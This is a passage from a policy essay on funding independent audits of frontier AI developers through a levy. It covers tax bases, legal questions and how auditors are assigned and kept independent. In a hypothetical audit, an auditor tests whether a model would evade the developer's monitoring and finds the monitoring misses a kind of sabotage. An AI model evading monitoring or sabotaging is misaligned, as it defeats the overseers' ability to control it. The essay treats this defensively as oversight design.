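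A revenue levy would still miss a developer that trained an extremely capable model and used it only internally. A minimum fee for every developer above some level of training computation, even those that sell nothing, could fix this.

Capital spending, the base Koivula and Tlaie proposed, has a bigger gap because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and would pay mainly through slightly higher rents. Amazon would owe more than either of them, and some of its bill would be for warehouses unless officials separated these from its AI spending. Economists also have a general objection to taxing investment. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings, argue that AI taxes should distinguish final services from productive investment. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the article.) A 0.05% levy would have only a tiny effect on investment,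 so the better reason to avoid this base is that it misses developers that rent their computing power.

Training computation tracks risk more closely, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Several AI laws and bills already use it to decide which developers to regulate. But the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Under a levy of $5 million per 10^26 operations, a developer that found a way to train the same model with half the computation would pay half as much, though the model would be just as dangerous.

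*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, opposes any tax on computing power. It responds to proposals for a tax big enough to slow AI down or to replace lost taxes on wages, and an audit levy would do neither.

Profit is the worst base for the levy. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Google and Meta would have to cover their loss-making competitors' share, as they do under Europe's platform fee. International companies can also shift profits to low-tax countries by transferring software and patents to affiliates there.

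A fixed fee of $5 million per model would be trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a small start-up. A fee per hour of audit work is fairer. If an auditor who costs $900,000 a year works 1,800 hours, the fee would be $500 an hour. But the fund would receive nothing before an audit began, so it would need another source of money to train auditors and develop tests.

A levy on revenue combined with a minimum fee would probably work best. The levy could raise most of the money, and the fee would ensure that developers with powerful models but few sales also contribute.

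### The problem of counting tokens

Politicians have shown more interest in taxing tokens than in most of these other bases. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, had proposed a token tax. Steyer proposed charging "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data but did not specify the fraction. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a policy group, doubted that anyone could define the unit and said "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

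The most detailed attempt to solve this comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*. They want to tax AI to replace government revenue lost to automation, but an audit levy on tokens would need the same checks. Under their scheme, the company that supplies the computing power, usually a cloud company, verifies the developer's count and reports the tax to the government. If one method fails, it moves on to the next:

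1. *Black-box audit.* The cloud company keeps its own record of tokens and compares it with the developer's. It has no access to the inner workings of the model.
2. *Norm rate.* The cloud company identifies the kind of model and applies a standard charge, which an independent commission would calculate from average use and keep up to date. Different languages would have different rates, because models split them into different numbers of tokens. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil companies.
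3. *White-box audit.* The developer shows an outside auditor how the model produced its output, so that the auditor can confirm the count. Irwin and colleagues keep this until last because it exposes trade secrets.

A dishonest developer has several ways to cheat on a black-box audit. It can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way and report the smallest count. Many models generate long hidden reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can't see how many tokens it used. The developer might also run a cheaper model than the one it claims to be running.

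Irwin and colleagues suggest researching watermarks, ways of estimating hidden reasoning from questions and answers, and sealed areas of a chip that could confirm the count without revealing what users wrote. None of these is ready. They acknowledge that black-box audits and norm rates are unsolved, so for now auditors would have to do a white-box audit of every developer to calculate the levy it owes.

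Checking is also a problem when the developer owns the data centre. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on the combined company, so Google, for example, would check its own count. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud company to check it. For that case, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into tracking advanced chips, including an international register.

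Much of this machinery is unnecessary if the levy is a percentage of the price. In Irwin and colleagues' example, a 10% tax on tokens that sell for $1 is ten cents. To check that, an official mainly needs to know what the customer paid, as with any sales tax. Token counts matter if the charge is a fixed amount per token, or if customers pay a flat monthly subscription and officials want to charge heavy users more. Neither is particularly necessary for an audit levy, so taxing revenue seems a simpler way to reach nearly the same companies.

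Irwin and colleagues would also exempt business customers, because taxing them would discourage investment. Steyer instead wanted to charge large companies but not consumers. An audit levy shouldn't copy either rule, since a model's dangers don't depend much on whether a business or a consumer bought the tokens. A follow-up project seeking donations on Manifund, a research funding site, still lists reliable auditing and the legal obstacles among its open questions.

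### A worked example

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. A 0.05% levy on that spending would raise about $362.5 million. Amazon and Alphabet increased their plans after that count, so the levy would raise somewhat more.

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had topped $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. A 0.1% levy on this revenue would raise about $135 million a year from the two companies together.

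| Base and rate | Assumed amount | Yield | Share of the $190 million needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of four companies' capital spending | $725 billion | $362.5 million | 191% |
| 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $135 billion | $135 million | 71% |
| Any percentage of OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit | None | None | 0% |
| $5 million per model | 20 models | $100 million | 53% |
| $500 per hour of audit work | 216,000 hours | $108 million | 57% |

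The number of models is invented. The hours are those of the 120 auditors in the earlier estimate, so that fee pays only for the audits. The table leaves out training computation because developers don't publish their totals.

The capital-spending figure looks generous, but it includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out developers that rent their computing power. It has also grown much faster than the likely cost of audits. Koivula and Tlaie expected the largest contributions to be about $50 million, when the biggest companies were spending around $100 billion a year. Amazon's chief executive said in July 2026 that the company would spend $220 billion, so its contribution at the same rate would be $110 million. Contributions could fall just as fast if companies stopped building data centres, even though their existing models would still need auditing.

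A revenue run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so at a fast-growing company it is well above what the company earned over the past year. A levy on last year's revenue would therefore raise less at first than an estimate based on the run rate. When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the two companies split the price, and the law would have to specify which part each counts as revenue.

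But the $135 million leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and every other firm. OpenAI and Anthropic alone could cover the whole $190 million at a rate of about 0.14%. Even if every audit cost as much as Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the two companies could cover the resulting $1.2 billion at a rate of just under 0.9%.

Other proposals would take far more. Casar's 3% would raise around $4 billion from the same revenue. The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won’t make Australia an AI nation* suggests a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI providers and data-centre operators. The levy would be modelled on Australian farm levies that fund agricultural research, and the money would go to public computing and AI research.

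### Small companies, open models and foreign developers

A threshold would exempt companies whose payments would hardly cover the cost of collecting them. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to tax AI companies' equity starts at $200 million of gross receipts from AI, according to the text from his office. Thomson Reuters reported that the bill also sets a threshold of training computation to decide which models count, and that the Commerce secretary would adjust it every year. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for audits also combine size with money spent on AI.

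An audit levy could charge only the revenue above the threshold. With a $200 million threshold and a rate of 0.1%, a company with $300 million in AI revenue would owe $100,000, and no company would have a reason to keep its revenue just below the threshold. The minimum fee needs more care, because a new company might train a large model before it has many customers. The law could let such a company pay in instalments, or base the fee on how much money it has raised.

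If a small company's model is dangerous enough to need an audit, the fund should still pay for it. Larger developers may not like subsidising a smaller one's audit, but otherwise the model would go unchecked because its maker can't afford an auditor.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to charge because they may earn little from a model that thousands of companies use. They also can't recall the model if an auditor later finds a fault. Casar's bill would instead charge companies that run an open model, but only if they use it to reduce their workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That condition makes some sense for a tax that pays for jobs, but it would be a strange test for an audit levy, because a model can help someone attack a power station without replacing any workers.

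The minimum fee would apply to an open-weight developer that trained a very large model. But it might lead some developers to stop releasing their models openly, and researchers rely on open models for work that closed developers won't allow. A legislature could reasonably exempt universities and nonprofits, and collect the levy from cloud companies that sell access to open models.

A levy on sales to customers in the country, wherever the developer is based, would treat an American and a Chinese developer alike and give neither a reason to move its headquarters. If the United States, Britain and the EU each charged 0.1% on sales to their own customers, no sale would be charged twice. If they each taxed a company's worldwide revenue instead, they would charge the same sales more than once.

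A levy on local sales would raise very little in small countries. A country with 3% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales would collect about $4 million at a rate of 0.1%, less than a quarter of the cost of one audit. It would have to pool its money with other countries or accept their auditors' reports. A foreign developer with no office and no paying customers in the country might pay nothing. A fund could still pay auditors to test that developer's open models without its help, which is how METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

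Governments outside the United States also risk retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, which fell mainly on American companies. They suggest that countries act together, since a group is harder to threaten. Companies could avoid a levy on capital spending by building their data centres abroad. President Trump has threatened American companies that do this with "a tremendous tax", according to Mint's *Trump warns US tech firms of ‘tremendous tax’*, but he gave no details and hadn't yet discussed the idea with his officials.

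### Who would bear the cost, and would it slow innovation?

The company that pays a levy doesn't necessarily bear its cost. Telephone companies in the United States pay a share of their revenue into a fund for rural and low-income customers. They can pass the charge on to their own customers, and most do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

AI companies would probably try to do the same. If they passed on a 0.1% levy in full, a $20 subscription would go up by two cents, and a business that spent $1 million a year on AI would pay another $1,000. Competition might force them to absorb some of it, and their investors would pay that part. A fixed yearly fee is harder to pass on, because selling one more subscription doesn't increase it.

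The best answer to the claim that a levy would slow innovation is that these sums are small. Irwin and colleagues describe research showing that high taxes reduce patents and lead innovative firms to move, but those studies mostly concern income taxes many times larger than 0.1% of sales. A company that moved abroad to avoid the levy would quickly spend more on lawyers than it saved, and it would still owe the levy if it applied to local sales.

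Critics have a stronger case against larger AI taxes. The Tax Policy Center argues that such taxes have conflicting aims, since the more a tax reduces the use of AI, the less it collects. According to Thomson Reuters, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warned that a tax specifically on AI would slow adoption and might still not raise enough to deal with the national debt. An audit levy avoids this conflict because it only has to raise a small amount and doesn't have to discourage the use of AI.

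However, a low percentage doesn't help a start-up that has to pay a minimum fee. A $5 million fee would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $25 million in sales. If fifty states each set up their own fund, the charges and the cost of the paperwork could also add up to much more than 0.1%.

The rate may not stay low, either. The telephone fund's rate rose from under 6% in 2000 to 25.2% in early 2022, mainly because the revenue it was charged on shrank while the fund's spending didn't. An AI levy's rate could also rise if developers found ways to earn money that the levy didn't cover, or if politicians kept adding to what it paid for.

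The levy may be the smallest cost of being audited. If a new model would add 10% to OpenAI's revenue, and an audit delayed its release by a month, OpenAI would lose over $580 million in sales at a run rate of $70 billion. A year's levy at 0.1% would be $70 million. Whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on what the auditors found, not on how low the levy was.

### Is it a tax or a fee under American law?

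American courts have traditionally treated a fee as a payment for a benefit or service the payer receives, and a tax as a way to raise money for the public. An audit levy has features of both. A developer gets an audit it may need before selling a model, but most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise face the model's risks. The part of the levy that funds open research looks more like a tax.

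Whether a levy counts as a tax used to seem more important than it does now. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a conservative group challenged the telephone fund, officially the Universal Service Fund. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough for the fund's programmes without setting a rate or a maximum. A lower court had found that the payments were a tax because they didn't match what companies got in return, were often passed on to customers, and mostly helped people other than those paying. The group argued that Congress can't let an agency tax anyone without a numerical limit.

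The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that, whether a charge is a tax or a fee, Congress must give the agency a general policy to follow and boundaries it can't cross. The requirement to collect a "sufficient" amount meant the agency could raise neither less nor more than the programmes needed. This limited the agency only because the law also specified who should receive the subsidies and what kinds of services they could cover.

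An AI levy could use the telephone fund's formula, which divides the fund's expected costs for the next quarter by the companies' expected revenue. With a yearly budget of $190 million and yearly revenue of $135 billion, the rate is 0.14%, the same as before. The law would need to say which developers must have audits, what the audits must cover and what else the fund may pay for, because simply telling an agency to collect enough "to make AI safe" would likely cause problems.

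A maximum rate would also be prudent, although the court doesn't require one. The three dissenting justices thought the word "sufficient" set no real limit. Justice Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, wrote separately that giving such powers to an independent agency is more doubtful than giving them to officials under the president. The Congressional Research Service says the court could reconsider its general test in a later case. A legal maximum of, say, 0.3% would make a challenge harder and reassure companies that the rate couldn't gradually rise as the telephone fund's did.

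The ruling also affects who could run an AI audit fund. A private nonprofit manages the telephone fund from day to day and estimates its costs. The court accepted this because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's directors, approves its budget and makes the final decision on the rate. In 1936, the court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors. Congress would therefore risk having the levy struck down if it let the Frontier Model Forum, or any other group of AI companies, decide what their rivals owe.

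To collect a compulsory charge, a private fund administrator must answer to public officials, which makes it harder to keep the administrator independent of politicians as well as companies. This oversight exposes it to the kind of political pressure that shrank the accounting board's budget. The law could reduce this risk by giving officials the final say on the rate but not on which auditor examines which company.

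Whether the levy is a tax or a fee also affects how it can be created. An agency that Congress has allowed only to charge fees can't use them to raise general revenue, so it couldn't create an audit levy by itself. The Constitution also requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House, though courts have made exceptions for charges that fund a particular programme.

### What could a state do?

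States have wide powers to tax, and Ramzanali lists many charges on AI that a state could adopt, though he warns that some of these powers are contested. The Constitution allows a state to tax only its fair share of a company's business, so California couldn't charge a developer on all its worldwide sales just because its headquarters are there. The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act also prohibits state taxes that single out electronic commerce. A levy on AI services that customers buy online might well violate it, while a charge for the cost of inspecting a developer would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

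California's constitution makes a similar distinction. New state taxes need a two-thirds vote in the legislature, but a charge for the state's reasonable costs of carrying out inspections and audits doesn't count as a tax. So an ordinary majority could probably make developers pay for audits that the state arranged. If the charge also funded a large research programme, it could become a tax and need a two-thirds vote.

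Federal pre-emption could stop states from adopting any of these measures. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed a national framework that would broadly override state AI laws, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have overridden state laws on outside audits, though Trahan's new version would leave states more room to legislate.

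An ordinary state sales or corporate tax would be the safest from federal pre-emption because it would apply to AI companies and other businesses alike. It would also be the least useful to auditors unless the legislature reserved some of the revenue for them. A charge only on frontier developers that also required them to accept the fund's auditor would look much more like the AI regulation that Congress might override. If Congress wants to leave states free to fund auditors, it should explicitly exempt such charges in the bill rather than leave courts to decide whether they are pre-empted.

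### Earmarking in Britain and the EU

British taxes normally go into the government's main account, and the Treasury has long been reluctant to reserve them for one purpose. Parliament can make exceptions, as it did for gambling. But naming a levy after a purpose doesn't guarantee that the government will spend the money on it. For example, the government sets the apprenticeship budget separately from the apprenticeship levy that employers pay, and has often spent less than the levy raised. Money from an AI levy would be safer if the law put it into a separate fund and listed what the fund could pay for.

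Creating a tax is harder for the EU because all 27 governments normally have to agree to it. The EU can charge platforms a fee under the Digital Services Act without unanimous agreement because the fee covers the cost of supervising them. The EU also usually puts all its income into one budget, but its rules allow exceptions such as the platform fee, which goes towards that supervision.

A fee for AI audits could follow the same route if the European Commission appointed the auditors and charged developers no more than the audits cost. The law should contain the whole formula for the fee, to avoid an annulment like that of the platform fee. If the fee also paid for open research, a developer could more easily argue that it was really a tax and had therefore needed every government's approval.

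## How could a fund choose and pay auditors without creating new dependence?

A fund can stop a developer from choosing its auditor or deciding what the auditor earns. But the developer would still control much of what the auditor sees, and the auditor would have a reason to please the fund that pays it.

### Dividing the money

Kalkar and colleagues have written the most detailed rules so far for spending a compulsory fund. In their design, a licensing body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and reviews their work. The fund administrator belongs to this body but has separate governors. An outside accountant checks the fund's books every year.

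The administrator divides the money into five accounts:

1. *Core verification* pays for the audits.
2. *A protected reserve* pays for repeat tests, second opinions and work on incidents. Neither the companies nor the original auditor can block this spending.
3. *Shared methods and new entrants* pays for training, tests of evaluators' skill and methods that anyone can use.
4. *Public reporting* pays for publishing the combined findings of many audits.
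5. *Administration and oversight* pays for security, appeals, performance reviews and the fund's own running costs.

Kalkar and colleagues don't say how much each account should get. The reserve is probably the easiest to cut, since it looks idle in a year without incidents. The $190 million budget estimated earlier includes nothing for repeat audits. A reserve equal to a tenth of the $108 million for audits would add about $11 million.

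The people who review grant applications would have no part in licensing IVOs or awarding contracts. Otherwise an evaluator that annoyed the fund over an audit might lose its research money too.

Putting the administrator inside the licensing body saves money but concentrates power. Whoever appoints the body's leaders could influence who gets a licence, whose work passes review and, less directly, who gets paid. A legislature could instead create two separate bodies, but they would need more staff and duplicate some work.

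### One audit from start to finish

Suppose Larch, an invented developer, wants to release a model that must legally be audited. The administrator asks IVOs to propose ways to test whether the model would try to evade Larch's monitoring, and whether the monitoring would catch it. Larch can comment on technical details but has no vote.

Three IVOs bid, each with a plan that sets out its questions, methods and the evidence it needs. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, checks the bidders' competence, staffing and security before it looks at prices. The cheapest bidder has no secure way to handle Larch's records, so the committee rejects it. The other two ask for $4.5 million and $5 million, and the committee chooses the $4.5 million bid. At the earlier estimate of $900,000 per auditor per year, that pays for 20 auditors for three months.

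Larch complains that the winner lacks experience with AI agents. The administrator rejects the complaint because Larch can't document it.

The auditor then asks for six months of monitoring logs. Larch offers a summary instead, saying the logs contain trade secrets. A neutral arbitration authority, whose decision is final, orders Larch to show the logs on a secure system that prevents copying. If Larch had deleted the logs, the auditor would have had to report what it couldn't judge without them.

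The administrator pays $1.5 million when the auditor finishes collecting data, $1.5 million when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and $1.5 million for the final report. To be paid, the auditor must use certified staff and either follow its plan or justify any changes. It earns the same whether Larch passes or fails, and however many faults it finds. The administrator doesn't see the findings, because they might affect how it treats the auditor.

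The auditor reports that Larch's monitoring misses one kind of sabotage. Larch fixes the problem, and the auditor tests the fix. Larch disputes another finding, so the administrator uses the reserve to pay a second IVO to examine it. If the parties still disagree, the disagreement stays on the record.

Larch and the licensing body receive the full report. A regulator or court gets it if somebody needs to order a correction. The public gets a statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limits.

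That is less than METR and some other evaluators publish now. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said evaluators should share their results so others can judge the quality of the work. The fund could publish the full report by default and make Larch justify each deletion.

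Audits are also slow compared with model releases. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, while Larch's audit took three months after the bidding. The fund could assign an auditor to Larch for a year or two and have it update its plan for each model. This would save time, but the auditor and Larch's staff would get to know each other better, and that kind of familiarity caused concern at nuclear plants.

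Paying auditors to follow a plan could also discourage them from investigating surprises. Kalkar and colleagues allow exploratory work and want it reported separately from the planned tests, but a change that raises the cost would need approval. Leaving perhaps a fifth of each contract unassigned would let an auditor follow a lead immediately.

A fixed fee removes the incentive to prolong an audit to bill more hours, but it rewards auditors for doing as little as possible. The licensing body would therefore review a random sample of audits, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly would get no new assignments.

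### Lottery, rotation, bidding or a board

Kalkar and colleagues combine a committee with competitive bids, but a fund could assign auditors in other ways.

| Method | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Nobody can steer the choice | It may select an auditor without the right skills |
| Rotation | An auditor can't keep the same developer for long | Each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems |
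| Competitive bidding | Auditors have a reason to propose better tests | They may bid too low, or propose what they think the fund wants |
| Assignment by a board | The board can match skills to the job | Companies and politicians will lobby the board |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because any competent team could measure the same pollutants. AI auditors are less interchangeable. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and SecureBio tests whether models have dangerous biological skills. Neither is an obvious choice to examine a company's defences against hackers.

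The best arrangement is probably for a committee to decide which auditors are competent for a job and then draw lots among them, with a limit on how long any auditor can audit the same developer. Drawing lots would make it harder for a committee member to reward a friend or punish a critic. It would help little if only one auditor qualified, which could happen often in the first few years.

### The board that Congress almost created

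Congress came close to taking a similar choice away from companies that sell bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for a mortgage security from one rating agency could go to another. In 2010, during the debate on what became the Dodd-Frank Act, Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed a board to assign the rating agencies, with Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, as a co-sponsor.

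The SEC would have created the board and appointed its members, most of them representing investors. For each new structured finance product, such as a bundle of mortgages, the board would have picked the agency to give the first rating. It could have used a lottery, a rotation or another method, as long as the issuer had no say. It would have reviewed the agencies' performance and could have given more work to the better ones. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings and could have bought additional ratings from agencies they chose.

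The Senate adopted the amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. The House bill had no such board, and the negotiators who combined the bills replaced the board with a study. The final act gave the SEC two years to examine the conflict of interest and the alternatives. The SEC then had to create an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate, and use Franken's plan unless it preferred another.

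In its December 2012 report, the SEC described arguments for and against Franken's board and several other models. It endorsed none of them and proposed a public discussion, which it held in May 2013. In 2014 it adopted rules to keep sales considerations out of ratings, but it never set up the board.

Opponents had argued that agencies would work less hard if a board guaranteed them business, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's opinion. They also doubted that a board could tell which agencies were accurate. Supporters replied that agencies already competed, but for the issuer's favour.

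All three objections apply to AI auditors, and the one about accuracy applies more strongly to them than to rating agencies. The fund could discourage lazy auditing by withholding future work from careless auditors, but it would have to judge them by how carefully they had worked, since it couldn't easily check whether their findings were right.

Franken's plan also shows that a law can change who chooses without changing who pays. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign an IVO under the FRONTIER Act and make the developer pay a fixed price, without creating a levy. That would remove much of the IVO's incentive to be lenient, though it wouldn't pay for training, research or spare capacity.

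The plan failed after Congress left the decision to a regulator, and the FRONTIER Act also leaves most of the rules on IVOs' independence to later regulations. Lawmakers who consider neutral assignment essential should write it into the law itself. The law should also address second opinions, because a developer that dislikes its assigned audit could pay another firm for a more favourable one and publicise that instead.

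### When the developer controls the door

Assigning auditors to developers wouldn't help if the auditors still depended on the developers' goodwill for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her remark covered contracts as well as access, so it doesn't show how evaluators behave when only access is at stake. But an unpaid evaluator that exists to study frontier models also has a lot to lose if a developer shuts it out.

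OpenAI's safety framework left it largely up to the company whether to use outside testers, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI promised to work with them if it thought a model needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over what the test runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to models. It examines documents on 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. None of the evaluators who controlled only the design had more than partial independence.

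That finding follows partly from the definition, since Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can run and sustain its tests without someone else's approval. Their distinction between grants and computing credits is still useful to a fund. They treat a grant as mostly under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, and a company's computing credits as only partly so. Levy money would be like a grant if the fund committed it for several years.

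A legal right of access is the obvious remedy. The FRONTIER Act would create one. Draft EU rules would give the European Commission extensive access for its own evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, the EU draft covers model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the systems that host them and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

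The main drawback of giving auditors access to a model's weights is the security risk. Each auditor is another person a thief could bribe or hack, so the fund would have to pay for background checks and secure rooms. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which Google supported, sets out the risks of each kind of access and proposes controls. Technology can also hide an auditor's questions from the developer, so that the developer can't train its model to answer them. In a pilot by AVERI, described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google couldn't see the questions that the evaluator put to its model.

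Compelling companies to cooperate may also make them less helpful. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only meeting a legal requirement. A company might hand over every file an auditor has a right to request without saying which ones matter.

Computing power needs a different rule. The fund could buy access to developers' models for auditors, so that they wouldn't have to rely on free access, but some of the levy would then go back to the companies that paid it. Unreleased models have no market price, so the law would have to set one, perhaps equal to what it costs the developer to run the model.

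### Who decides what the public reads?

METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much a company can influence a report without paying for it. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It described its access as unprecedented and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

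Anthropic then removed parts of the report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the cuts limited how precisely METR could explain its estimates. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the cuts included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the danger that worried METR.

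That is a reasonable argument, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also let METR publish its unwelcome main conclusion. Still, the company that gains from secrecy shouldn't make the final decision about what is too dangerous to publish. A law could let the auditor publish any deleted passage after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless a neutral reviewer agreed to the deletion. The reviewer would sometimes make mistakes, and if one gave rivals a useful method, it couldn't be undone.

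### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also learn from employees, who know which records to ask for. OpenAI's dismissal of three people in October 2026 may have made employees less willing to help. According to CNBC, two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, while OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information.

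Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared this would lead the company to cut corners on safety without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be at least partly true, because an employee could break a rule on confidential information by telling an evaluator something important. Either way, other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

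A law could protect employees who give information to the assigned auditor through a secure channel. The fund would pay for the channel, and auditors would owe the same duty of confidentiality as the company's staff. The company would lose some control over its secrets and might struggle to discipline an employee who used the channel as cover for a real leak. Protecting only disclosures to the assigned auditor would reduce that risk, but the law would not cover an employee who went to a different evaluator or a journalist.

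### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September 2026, the day that Anthropic named Accenture as its evaluator. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation groups. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets five conditions:

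- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full control of their reports. Frontier developers shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may ask for deletions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy, security or intellectual property.
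- Companies shouldn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding if they publish them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Accenture would have trouble meeting the first condition because of its joint business group with Anthropic. The letter doesn't say who should pay evaluators. A levy would give them secure funding, but so would a contract the company couldn't cancel.

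The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of more detailed terms. The standard covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods and draw its own conclusions, and openness about both. At a minimum, evaluators should be free to put any question to the model, and ideally they should have access to its inner workings. Evaluators record on a checklist which conditions they met.

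SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for versions of a model without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. It reports when its access was inadequate, and it doesn't let developers delete results to hide bad performance. It also asks some companies to pay for its work, as long as the money doesn't depend on the findings. So AEF-1 lets auditors take payment from the companies they audit, the arrangement a levy is supposed to replace.

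### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Some critics doubt that the Forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a blog post of 28 November, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked readers how much they would trust groups with similar ties to BP and Shell to oversee oil companies.

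His map shows connections, but these aren't evidence that anyone softened a finding. A donor with shares in an AI company may want the company to prosper, but may also be donating out of fear of AI. Bak-Coleman replies that public trust depends on how the structure looks as well as on individuals' motives. That matters for an auditor because its main product is a report that people need to believe.

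People involved with the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and on 3 December he answered with a second post about its gaps, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He objects that the standard's employment question covers only evaluators who *currently* work for the company or a direct competitor. It misses people who left last month or are discussing a job. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

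One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's report on Anthropic. An evaluator who worked on it was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites the report's disclosure section, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks. His stronger complaint is that the standard has no specific question about job talks.

He also points out that AEF-1 bars the evaluated company from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its Goodfire shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would allow the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

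His remaining objections concern relatives and friends, the hope of future access, and donors with stakes in AI companies. For example, an evaluator could give shares to a sister, and no specific question on the checklist would cover it. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so an honest evaluator should report many of these ties anyway. But specific questions are harder to overlook, and adding them would take little effort. The Forum doesn't appear to have published a reply to either post.

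### Jobs, shares and donors

A fund could turn these criticisms into conditions for receiving its money, though some would be expensive. Auditors' hope of a job at a developer is probably the hardest influence to remove. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. He thinks access may attract experts even more than money does, because so much of what they want to study happens inside the companies.

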